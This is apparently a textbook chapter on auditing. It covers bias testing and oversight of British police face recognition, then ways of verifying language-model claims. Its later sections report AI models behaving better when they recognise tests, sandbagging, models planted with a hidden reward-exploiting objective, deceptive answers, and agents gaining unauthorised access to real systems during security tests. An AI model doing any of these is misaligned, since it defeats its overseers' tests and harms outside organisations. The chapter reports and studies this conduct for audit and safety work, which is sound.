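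The auditor should also check where the images came from. Facebook's deepfake detection competition used videos of paid actors who had consented to the use of their likeness. This is far better than copying photographs from social media, but consent to help detect deepfakes doesn't automatically cover a test of police software. The auditor should ask what the participants agreed to and whether they can withdraw.

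The FakeFinder auditors sorted faces by hand into East Asian, Black, South Asian, White, female and male. They acknowledged that these labels recorded how the subjects looked to the labellers, which might not match how the subjects would describe themselves, and that a more diverse team should have done the labelling. Asking people directly is more respectful and usually more accurate. Perceived race can still be relevant when auditors want to know how a person's appearance affects the model, though for a camera, skin tone under known lighting may be more useful than either perceived or self-described race.

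In Great Britain, Sikhs who wear turbans are legally exempt from wearing helmets on building sites. If the invented helmet system treated a turban as a bare head, it would report the same workers to their manager every day. To test for this error, the auditor needs images of turbans, which can reveal a worker's religion. The auditor could pay volunteers to walk past the cameras for an hour, test the system on that footage and delete it on an agreed date. The developer would then not need to search its stored video for Sikh workers who never agreed to take part.

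## British police face recognition under three kinds of examination

British police use face recognition to identify unknown people in images from street cameras, phones, doorbells and social media. Since 2025, a measurement laboratory has tested the software, the police inspectorate has looked at how officers use it, and the data-protection regulator has audited how forces handle the personal data involved.

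The searches run on the Police National Database, which police forces across the UK share. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), users can search about 19 million custody images, the photographs police take of people they detain. Forces make around 25,000 searches a month, using an algorithm from the vendor Cognitec. This is retrospective face recognition because it works on existing pictures, whereas live face recognition scans people as they walk past a camera.

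An officer submits a picture, called the probe image, and the algorithm scores each custody image for its similarity to the probe. The system returns a list of candidates, which can be limited to those scoring above a threshold. A trained operator compares the faces by eye and passes any confirmed match to the investigating officer, who reviews it again. Under Home Office policy, the result is intelligence, meaning a lead that needs support from other evidence before anyone acts on it.

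The two reviews are not fully independent, because the investigating officer sees the match only after a trained colleague has confirmed it. Both reviewers also have a difficult task, because the wrong faces on the list were selected from 19 million images for looking most like the person in the picture.

### The laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec algorithm with 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. Of these, 168 were White, 111 Black, 98 Asian and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity. All had agreed that their pictures could be used in police tests. The images dated from 2022, when the Metropolitan Police needed them for a test of a different algorithm, NEC's NeoFace.

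The laboratory had 3,914 pictures of the volunteers, including custody-style portraits, selfies and photographs taken outdoors. For the database, it used about 180,000 real custody images, divided equally among Asian, Black and White men and women. It then ran two sets of searches. In 3,513 searches, the database also held another picture of the volunteer, so the algorithm had a true match to find. In the other 3,914 searches, the database held no picture of the volunteer, so every candidate was a different person. The second set gives the false positive identification rate (FPIR).

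With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right picture first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a system with no threshold also returns strangers whenever the person is absent, so the results at different thresholds are more informative:

| Threshold | True match returned | FPIR, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
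| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The laboratory tested whether differences in FPIR at a threshold of 0.8 were statistically significant. The gap between White subjects and both Asian and Black subjects was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), and so was the gap between Black women, at 9.9 per cent, and Black men, at 0.4 per cent. The difference between Asian and Black subjects was not significant. People aged 42 or over had a rate of 0.1 per cent, well below the rate for every younger group.

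Women also had a higher rate than men, with a p-value of 0.025. The laboratory did not correct for running several tests at once because it judged this unnecessary. If it had divided the usual significance limit of 0.05 among the six comparisons it made at this threshold, the limit for each would have been about 0.008. The difference between women and men would then not have been statistically significant, but the findings on ethnicity, age and Black women would have remained so.

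The 5.5 per cent rate is more than 130 times the 0.04 per cent rate for White subjects, but this ratio is unreliable. The standard error for White subjects is also 0.04 per cent, which is what the formula gives when only one person in a group has any false candidates, so the White figure probably comes from a single search. For Black women, the standard error of 2.6 points gives a range of roughly 5 to 15 per cent. The gap is certainly large, but the test can't show whether it is fiftyfold or two hundredfold.

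At a threshold of 0.9, the false candidates disappeared, but the algorithm returned the true match in 98 per cent of searches for Asian subjects, 91 per cent for White subjects and 87 per cent for Black subjects. Missed matches matter too, because victims of crime want the police to find the offender.

### Which threshold the police use

Neither the laboratory's report nor the Home Office's summary gives the threshold that police forces use. The Home Office says that "at the operational setting" the algorithm returned the true match in over 99 per cent of searches where one existed. In the laboratory's table, that rate reaches 99 per cent only at thresholds of 0.8 and below. The police threshold is probably no higher than about 0.8, so the 9.9 per cent figure for Black women may be too low for the system in use. At a threshold of 0.75, that figure would be 38.5 per cent.

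The Home Office said that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where the gap appears at every threshold from 0.8 down. An auditor writing that summary should have named the setting and given the rates for each group.

Police chiefs had argued about the threshold long before the results became public. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that they had learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent, according to the council's documents. Forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

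The forces' concern was reasonable, because a search that returns nothing may leave a serious crime unsolved. However, a fall in the number of leads doesn't show how many good leads were lost. On the laboratory's photographs, even a threshold of 0.9 kept more than nine in ten true matches, but in practice three-quarters of the searches that had returned candidates no longer returned any. Many of the lost candidates may have been false matches, or real probe images may be so much worse than the laboratory's that true matches also score low.

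An auditor could compare the two thresholds by rerunning a few hundred old searches at each, using searches where other evidence later established who the person was. This would show how many correct identifications the higher threshold misses and how many innocent people it keeps off the list. The choice of threshold depends on both figures, but neither appears in the published debate.

### From 180,000 images to 19 million

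The real database is about 100 times larger than the laboratory's. The FPIR usually rises with the size of the database, so the real rate is probably higher for everyone.

The gap between groups could also change. The National Physical Laboratory found that most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image. Its test database held about 30,000 images from each of the six groups, but in the arrest figures the laboratory cites, Black women account for 1 per cent of arrests and White men for 69 per cent. If custody images follow the same pattern, the real database holds about 190,000 images of Black women, six times as many as in the test, and 13 million of White men, more than 400 times as many. The rate for White men could therefore rise much more than the rate for Black women. Finding out would require a test on a database of realistic size and composition.

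A false candidate harms the person in the custody image, whom the police may investigate, rather than the unknown person in the probe. The laboratory therefore also estimated who would wrongly appear at the top of the list if the people in probe images had the same demographic mix as those arrested. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 9 per cent of these false candidates but 1 per cent of arrests, and Asian men made up 27 per cent but 7 per cent of arrests. White men made up only 29 per cent of the false candidates. The laboratory rightly points out that the choice of people to search for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's own bias, but a police force is responsible for both.

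The test images were also much better than many that police have to work with. The laboratory cropped them to show the head and shoulders, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and photographers had retaken most pictures that were out of focus. For 28 images with odd results, staff could mark the position of the eyes by hand and run the search again. In some of these, a small face in the background had caused a false match. Marking the eyes by hand is a legitimate feature of the software, but it means the laboratory's score includes the work of people who noticed that something had gone wrong.

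### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia, a French company. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test on the same volunteers. At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981, the algorithm found every true match and returned no strangers. (Idemia uses a different scale from Cognitec, so these numbers can't be compared with 0.8.)

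Outside that range, differences appeared again. At a threshold of 2,010, which gave an overall FPIR of 5 per cent, the only significant difference was between age groups, with an FPIR of 8.2 per cent for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8 per cent for those aged 42 or over. At a very strict threshold of 7,727, the algorithm found the true match in 95.3 per cent of searches for Black men but 90.2 per cent of searches for Black women. Cognitec's large ethnic gap in false candidates did not recur, which is an improvement.

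A perfect score still leaves some doubt, partly because the test included only 60 Black women. By the same calculation that required 59 staged trials of the invented helmet detector, finding no errors among 60 people shows with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 5 per cent of Black women would be matched to a stranger. The laboratory also used the same images to find the error-free range and to report the result. Blurred images could produce lower scores for true matches, so a search with a threshold of 3,500 might miss people who were found in the test. The laboratory warns that users may have to adjust the threshold for image quality.

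The laboratory called Idemia's algorithm "equitable" within the error-free range, but gave no such overall verdict on Cognitec's. One of its criteria counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, so a smaller test is easier to pass because it is less able to detect differences. Under this rule, Cognitec's algorithm would count as equitable at 0.85, although the rate was 1.2 per cent for Black women and zero for White women. A better criterion would set a maximum acceptable gap and require enough volunteers to show that the true gap is smaller.

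The Home Office said in December 2025 that it would test the new algorithm in operation early in 2026. A good operational test would use real probe images and the full database, and record what happened after each search.

### The inspectorate's report

The laboratory's test did not cover the people who review the candidates. The Home Office pointed to their review when it published the results, saying that trained users and investigators visually check every possible match and always have. It also asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to examine the practice.

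The inspectorate reported on 11 November 2026 that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026). Some didn't make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match, and in a small number of cases officers relied on the results so heavily that they took inappropriate action.

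In audit terms, the human review was a well-designed control that did not always operate. The police had reissued their training and guidance after the laboratory's test, so gaps in the instructions do not fully explain the failures. Human review is also a poor safeguard against bias. If the software puts more innocent Black women on the list, reviewers who make errors at the same rate for every group will wrongly suspect more Black women. Reviewers would have to be more careful with the groups for whom the software makes more mistakes, and they can do that only if someone tells them which groups those are.

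Users had also submitted blurred images and images with several faces, which makes the results less reliable. The laboratory's staff had dealt with background faces by hand, but an officer in a hurry may not notice the problem. The software could ask the user to mark the right face, or it could reject images below a minimum quality.

Inspectors also found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted. Even if the algorithm works perfectly, a search can return people as candidates whose images should no longer be in the database. A laboratory that assembles its own database cannot detect this problem.

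Missing records are a serious matter because police use face recognition so often. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, reports that the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, 74 per cent of which returned at least one possible match. Inspectors also found that police did not always record their use of the system, so someone could become a suspect with nothing on file to explain why.

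Without the outcomes, nobody can tell how many of those possible matches were right, but the laboratory's rates show how much depends on the threshold. If those rates applied to real searches at 0.8, a result of 74 per cent would mean that about 2,000 searches a year returned a stranger when the person was not in the database. At 0.7, the number would be about 36,000, or 18 times as many. Both figures are rough because real images are worse and the real database is larger. Knowing the threshold the police use would narrow the range, but they have not published it.

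Police leaders and critics drew different conclusions from the report. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities" and said police were committed to using it responsibly. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said the findings showed a significantly higher risk of innocent people being arrested for crimes in towns they had never visited. The findings support her concern, but they don't include a rate of wrongful arrests. To estimate that rate, an auditor would need to follow a random sample of searches through to their outcomes.

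### The Information Commissioner's audits

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data-protection law. It audits police forces to check whether they have a lawful reason to hold and use people's face data, keep it accurate and secure, and delete it on time. In August 2026 it published a report on face recognition in law enforcement. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* describes compliance as mixed across the sample of forces audited for the report.

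Compliance was better for live than for retrospective face recognition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. Matters needing urgent attention included senior oversight, staff training and clear records of where personal data comes from and who receives it. The ICO also told forces to obtain images for retrospective searches from appropriate sources, keep them no longer than necessary, and check their systems for accuracy and bias.

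Retrospective searches get less scrutiny than live deployments, perhaps because they take place at an officer's desk, while live deployments are public events with vans, signs and protesters. But searching 19 million people's photographs is still a considerable intrusion.

The data-protection audits and the inspection both found problems with training, records and retention. These findings are more convincing because the two bodies work separately and under different rules. The regulator, however, learned of the algorithm's bias late. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), issued the day after the laboratory's results came out, deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had learned of the bias only the previous week and was disappointed, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. If the Guardian's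 dates are right, police leaders had known about the bias for more than a year.

A regulator with strong legal powers can still fail to ask for a test report it doesn't know exists. An auditor can reduce this risk by asking the auditee for a list of every evaluation it has commissioned, finished or not, with the date and the client. The auditor can then ask the vendor and the laboratories that do such work the same question.

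### Essex Police and a borrowed threshold

Essex Police used live face recognition software from Corsight, whose product the British Standards Institution had evaluated in 2025. Critics said the force had taken its threshold from tests of another vendor's algorithm. This would be a basic mistake, because the National Physical Laboratory warns that scores depend on the algorithm and that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable.

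A threshold from one product is more likely to be wrongly used in another when their scales look the same. A score of 0.6 might mean a very close resemblance in one and a weak one in the other. The mistake is unlikely between Idemia, with a threshold of 3,500, and Cognitec, whose thresholds in the test ran from 0.7 to 0.9. Small differences in threshold are enough to matter. On the laboratory's images, lowering Cognitec's threshold from 0.85 to 0.75 raised the FPIR from 0.2 to 13.1 per cent.

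The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) records that Essex Police paused its live deployments ahead of the regulator's audit, after identifying potential risks of inaccuracy and bias. An audit can be useful before it begins if it prompts the auditee to look for problems itself.

The standards body's evaluation of Corsight could not have shown whether a police force was using a threshold taken from a test of a different product or version, because it checked whether the software performed as the company claimed, not how the force had set it up. An auditor could have found such a mismatch in an hour by asking for the test report that justified the threshold and checking whether the vendor and version on its cover matched the installed software.

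### Who asked for each examination

The bodies differ in their independence as well as in what they looked for.

| Examination | Who started it | Main evidence | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | The Home Office, with the police's chief scientific adviser | Searches with known right answers | What officers do with the results |
| Inspection | The inspectorate, at the Home Office's request | Police practice and records | How often the possible matches are wrong |
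| Data-protection audits | The regulator | Compliance with data-protection law | Test results that nobody disclosed |

The laboratory was independent of Cognitec and Idemia, and its report included many findings that were probably unwelcome to its client, the Home Office. But the Home Office had bought the algorithm, helps to run the database and wrote the summary that most people would read first. It commissioned the testing in winter 2023, and the results came out in December 2025. The public would have benefited more from the laboratory's independence if the contract had set a publication date and required the report to state the operating threshold.

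The Home Office also asked for the inspection, but left its timing and publication to the inspectorate. Hancock (2026) explains in *HMICFRS Activity Report*, a briefing for a local audit committee, that the inspectorate has a regular programme covering all 43 forces in England and Wales and that the Home Secretary can also commission inspections. The inspectorate criticised the legal position as well as the police, saying that no comprehensive statutory framework governs the technology. The regulator had the most freedom to choose its subject, though its remit is data protection, not policing as a whole.

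A week before the inspectorate reported, the government promised a new independent watchdog for police use of this and future technologies, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). To do better than the existing bodies, the watchdog would need to see unpublished test results, know the threshold in use and follow a random sample of searches from the probe image to the end of the investigation. Forces would also have to start recording the outcomes, because even a watchdog with legal powers could not obtain records that don't exist.

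## Verifying claims about how a model behaves

The laboratory that tested the British police software knew who was in every picture, so it could count the software's mistakes. Nobody has a list of right answers for a claim like "the model does not deceive users". A language model can give countless answers to countless questions, and reasonable people disagree about which are deceptive. Before testing the claim, the auditor and the developer have to agree on how to define deception, which questions to sample, what failure rate to tolerate and which version to test.

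### Turning the claim into a test

Suppose the invented helmet developer adds a language model assistant that answers site managers' questions about the alerts, and advertises that the assistant does not deceive them. A manager asks whether camera 2 worked all night. The assistant says it did, although the log it has just read shows a two-hour gap. The answer is false, but the assistant may have misread the log.

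Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) defines AI deception as a system knowingly and covertly pursuing a misaligned goal (one its developers did not intend) by causing a false belief in a developer or user. To apply this definition, an auditor would have to work out what goal the system was pursuing, which is difficult even when the subject is a person.

Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest answers from language models, has a rule that is easier to apply. In its simplest setting, Goyal and colleagues count an answer as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. The helmet auditor could apply the second half of that rule by asking the assistant about the same log several times in neutral words. If the assistant reports the gap each time, but denies it when the manager mentions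 a bonus for keeping the cameras running, misreading is unlikely to explain the denial.

The definition also has to settle awkward cases. In another Liars' Bench setting, a user states a harmful purpose and the model pretends not to know the answer to their question. The benchmark counts this as a lie, but a developer might call it good behaviour. If the parties haven't agreed how to classify such cases, the developer can argue for whichever classification improves the score.

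The choice of questions matters just as much. A random sample of last month's questions would show how often the assistant deceives managers in ordinary use, but most would be routine, such as how many alerts there were on Tuesday. A tester could instead write questions that give the assistant a reason to lie, for example by asking it to report its own mistakes. This finds failures much faster but, like red teaming, does not show how common they are in ordinary use.

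For a language model, the version also includes the developer's standing instructions, the tools the model can use and any filters on its output, all of which can change its behaviour. For example, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, the safeguards that normally accompany Anthropic's generally released models were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Testing without these safeguards is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but the results don't describe the product most customers use.

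As with the helmet detector, the tolerated rate can't be zero. A testable version of the helmet developer's claim might be: "On a random sample of managers' questions from March, version 2.1 of the assistant, with its normal instructions, contradicts a log it has read in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers." This is much narrower than the advertised claim. It also counts honest misreadings as failures, which the developer may dislike, but a manager who relies on a false answer is just as badly off when the mistake was honest.

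### The cost of excluding rare failures

An auditor needs 2,995 randomly sampled answers with no failures to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, using the zero-failure formula applied earlier to data records. A claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 answers, or about 474,000 if the auditor plans to tolerate one failure.

Even a deception rate of 1 in 100,000 conversations can be too high. A service with ten million conversations a day could pass a test that sets this limit and still deceive almost 100 people daily.

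Judging 300,000 answers usually takes more work than generating them. At two minutes each, a person would need 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Auditors therefore often use another language model as the judge, and its mistakes affect the result. If the judge catches only 80 per cent of deceptive answers, the auditor needs about 375,000 answers without a confirmed failure to support the same claim. If the judge also wrongly flags one honest answer in 1,000, someone has to check about 375 false alarms by hand. Auditors need to measure the 80 per cent figure separately, by testing the judge on answers that people have already assessed.

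The auditor can save a lot of work by testing each type of question separately. Suppose 0.1 per cent of managers' questions give the assistant a motive to lie, and it lies in response to 2 per cent of those. Those lies amount to one per 50,000 questions overall. A few hundred trials using only that type of question would give a rough estimate of the 2 per cent rate, whereas a random sample of all questions would have to be very large to reveal the problem. This works only if the auditor has thought of every type of question that leads to lies. Rewordings of one question also don't count as independent trials.

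### Tests that measure something else

A test can precisely measure the wrong thing. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to detect lies by language models, using examples in which the models were instructed either to tell the truth about a statement or to deceive. The detectors averaged an AUC of 0.99 on new statements of the same kind when they had the most data and full access to the models' internals. Guessing scores 0.5.

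The detectors' average score fell to 0.67 on types of lie absent from the training examples. On one of these types, they did no better than guessing, scoring 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral. In that type, the models chose a different answer from the one they gave under neutral conditions.

A seller could truthfully advertise the 0.99 as the score of a "lie detector". But every lie in training followed an instruction to deceive, and the detectors may have learned to recognise the effects of that instruction. Results for Llama fit this explanation, because the drop was smallest for a type of lie in which the model's instructions can also tell it to lie. The helmet assistant has no such instruction, so the detector would be least reliable for the lies its users are most worried about.

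An auditor can guard against this by testing the detector on a type of lie that its designers never used.

### Abilities that a test fails to draw out

Claims that a model cannot do something are harder to support than claims that it can, which one success is enough to prove. A failure may only mean that the tester wrote poor instructions, left out a useful tool or stopped too soon. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance.

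METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR could not determine an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tasks, and wrote that it would need to develop more hard ones to do so. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgement on the trend from earlier models, a small amount of information from Anthropic, and its own observations of the model misreading subtle instructions and choosing poor measures of success on an open-ended task. This evidence is a reasonable basis for a judgement, but an auditor shouldn't present that judgement as a measured limit.

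Anthropic has the same difficulty with its own tests. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models now score too close to the top for the tests to tell a strong model from a stronger one.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to use elicitation methods that minimise this risk. One useful method is to train the model briefly on correct solutions. If its scores jump after a few examples, it probably had the ability all along. To do this, the auditor needs permission to fine-tune the model, which Apollo Research wants to be part of evaluators' minimum access.

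### Models that recognise a test

Some language models behave better than usual when they detect that they are being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use "evaluation awareness". It sometimes appears in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. According to Apollo Research, the published reports on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta describe cases in which the models wrote that they might be in a test.

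Apollo Research worked with OpenAI to measure how reasoning about being in a test affects the behaviour of o3, an OpenAI model. When the researchers removed such reasoning, o3's rate of covert action rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they added it to other runs, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The result is fairly convincing because the rate changed in the expected direction both times and the two rates without such reasoning nearly agree, although editing a model's reasoning is artificial and could affect its behaviour for other reasons. For this model, an ordinary test could miss almost half of the covert behaviour.

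A model's written output doesn't always show what the model has recognised. Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in the internal activity of its model Mythos Preview in 6.5 per cent of cases, while the model's output mentioned a test in only 0.8 per cent. Using a newer method that translates internal activity into words, the company found such signs in 16 per cent of cases where the model had written nothing about a test. These percentages are rough indications, because they come from different methods and nobody can directly check what the model had recognised.

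Which tests a model recognises matters more than how many. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and deceives users 10 per cent of the time otherwise. If it recognises 16 per cent of the tests for deception, the auditor measures a deception rate of 8.4 per cent, which is slightly too low. If it recognises 95 per cent of them, the auditor measures 0.5 per cent. A model that recognises 16 per cent of all tests could easily recognise far more of those for deception, since a scenario that offers an obvious chance to lie may also look the most staged.

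Auditors can make tests more realistic by building them from real conversations. Auditors with deeper access can also suppress the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat.

A model that mistakes reality for a test can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

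### Answers that vary from run to run

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. The variation grows when a model works alone on a long task, because one early choice can affect everything that follows.

In a test of Mythos 5, AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left its internet access on. Anthropic reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

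That is 21 per cent of runs, and the Wilson formula gives a range of about 11 to 35 per cent for the true rate. If the true rate is 21 per cent, a tester who ran the challenge once would have had a 79 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. With five runs, that chance would have been 31 per cent, and the tester would need 13 runs to bring it below 5 per cent.

An auditor has to decide how many questions to ask and how often to repeat each one. New questions are generally more useful than repeats for estimating an average over ordinary use, but repeats are essential for a task where a single failure could be serious. The audit report should give failures as a share of all runs, because a developer who reruns a test until it passes can truthfully say that the model passed.

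### Selected and altered evidence

Auditors often depend on records that the auditee has chosen, and even an honest auditee can leave out relevant ones. Anthropic initially had an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts for runs in which Claude had reached the internet, and found three of the four incidents described above. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. The company discovered them in August while gathering material to share with METR, and found the fourth incident among them. When an auditor asks for complete records, the auditee can find problems while gathering them, before the auditor has read anything.

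Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

A random sample would do little to check that result. Even if an auditor read 300,000 of the unflagged transcripts and found nothing, the rest could still contain more than 4,000 incidents. An auditor could better test the search by planting, say, 100 realistic incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it finds. Finding four known incidents out of four is weak evidence. Even if they were typical, a search that catches only half of all incidents would find all four about 6 per cent of the time. The four may also have been easier to find than unknown incidents, since the people who designed the new search already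 knew about them.

A dishonest auditee could go further and alter the evidence. If the auditor sends a photograph of a bare-headed worker to the helmet developer's server, the server could run the model on a similar picture of a worker in a helmet and return that result instead. The result would be a real output of the real model, so it would not look strange. A proof of the kind described earlier, which ties a model's output to a particular input, would expose the substitution. Without one, the auditor has to detect it from whatever the developer reveals.

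### What access, queries and computing power buy

In an experiment published in November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured how well an auditor could perform three tasks, including detecting this kind of substitution. They wanted to know how much an auditor gains from deeper access to a model, more queries and more computing power, and whether more of one can make up for less of another.

The researchers replaced the human auditor with a small neural network, called a probe, and trained it to do each audit. They increased its access in steps. At the lowest level, the probe received only the model's final output, such as its decision or the text of its reply. At the next level, it received the raw score behind a decision, or a summary of the probabilities behind the words. After that, it had access to the model's hidden layers (the intermediate stages of the model's calculation), starting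 with the one nearest the output. The researchers measured computing power by the number of weights in the probe. They ran the audit 64 times, with different random choices, for each combination of access, queries and probe size.

| Task | Models audited | Queries | Weights in the probe | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Queries and computing power |
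| Detect substituted answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access to the internals |
| Detect lies | Four language models | 100 to 3,000 answers per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one hidden layer |

In the fairness task, each classifier made a yes-or-no prediction from five numbers, one of which showed which of two groups a person belonged to. The fairness gap is the difference between the average predictions for the two groups:

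Δ = |average of *f*(*x*) in group 1 − average of *f*(*x*) in group 0|

If a hiring model gives men an average score of 0.6 and women 0.5, the gap is 0.1. Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers with a wide range of gaps and measured the error in the probe's estimates. Using a larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With the larger probes, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined entirely by the model's outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough of them has little need to look inside the model.

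For the substitution task, a simulated developer received one input but returned the model's response to another. The developer chose the closest input that would reverse the decision while keeping the model about equally confident. With access only to the decisions, the probe scored an AUC of about 0.50, the same as guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer, which is closest to the input and probably keeps more information about it, added 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely made a difference.

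The lie-detection task used Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUC by an average of 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Without any hidden layers, 3,000 example answers gave an AUC of 0.90. With one hidden layer, 100 examples gave 0.92 and 3,000 gave 0.98. A probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

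On average, access to one hidden layer helped as much as slightly more than 2,900 extra examples, but this number varied by model. With only the text of the replies, the AUC was 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access raised it by 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which more examples could make up for the missing hidden layers. A regulator who set an access requirement after testing only Gemma would probably require too little access to Mistral.

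A simulated auditor can only partly stand in for a real one. The probes were trained on examples with known answers, including more than 1,000 classifiers whose fairness gaps Goyal and colleagues had measured. No auditor of a commercial hiring system has 1,000 similar systems to practise on. The classifiers were also tiny and trained on artificial data, and the lies came from a benchmark.

The simulation understates what an auditor could do in some ways. An auditor can read documents, interview engineers and follow up on a strange answer, but a probe can't, and a better-designed probe might get more from the same access. The simulation also overstates what an auditor could do in other ways. The results for combinations of resources show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, but a real auditor gets one attempt. The dishonest developer in the substitution task also returned genuine internal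 activity from the wrong input. A more determined developer could try to fake the activity itself, although Goyal and colleagues think faking many layers consistently would be harder than changing one answer.

The experiment is therefore better evidence about which resource matters for which task than about how accurate any real audit would be.

### Auditing games

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment called an auditing game. Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective, then asked human teams who knew nothing about the objective to investigate the model. Auditing games are useful because the organisers know the right answer and can tell whether an audit succeeded.

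Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers in place of human judges. The researchers planted the objective in two steps. They first taught the language model about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. It went on to exploit others that this training had never rewarded, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than just the specific behaviors it was trained on.

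Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included studying the model's internal activity, provoking unusual behaviour and searching the training data. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

This result is encouraging for auditors with deep access, but four teams is a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the overall result doesn't show which mattered more. A developer that shares its training records but not its weights might still give auditors much of what they need.

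Other researchers have since run similar games. Cywiński and colleagues (2025) used models with secret knowledge, and Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) used models with implanted behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) replaces the human teams with AI agents. One agent gets a tool for examining the model's internals and another works without it, so the difference in their results shows how useful the tool is. Agents can repeat an audit many times, which would overcome the problem of having only four teams.

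A harder problem is that the organisers planted the behaviour, usually with a short period of narrow training, and the results can change considerably with the training method. *Would this change your answer?* warns that a tool's success in such games may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. A team told to look for a hidden objective also has an advantage over an auditor who doesn't know whether there is one. A fairer game would include some models with nothing planted in them and count how often the auditors wrongly reported finding something.

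### How much white-box access helps

Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need white-box access because models increasingly recognise tests. It wants them to be able to read the model's complete chain of thought, examine its internal activity, fine-tune it, and test versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, Apollo says outside evaluators should be able to do the same. As a general rule, it proposes giving outside evaluators access equivalent to that of the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer shows that the outsiders don't need it.

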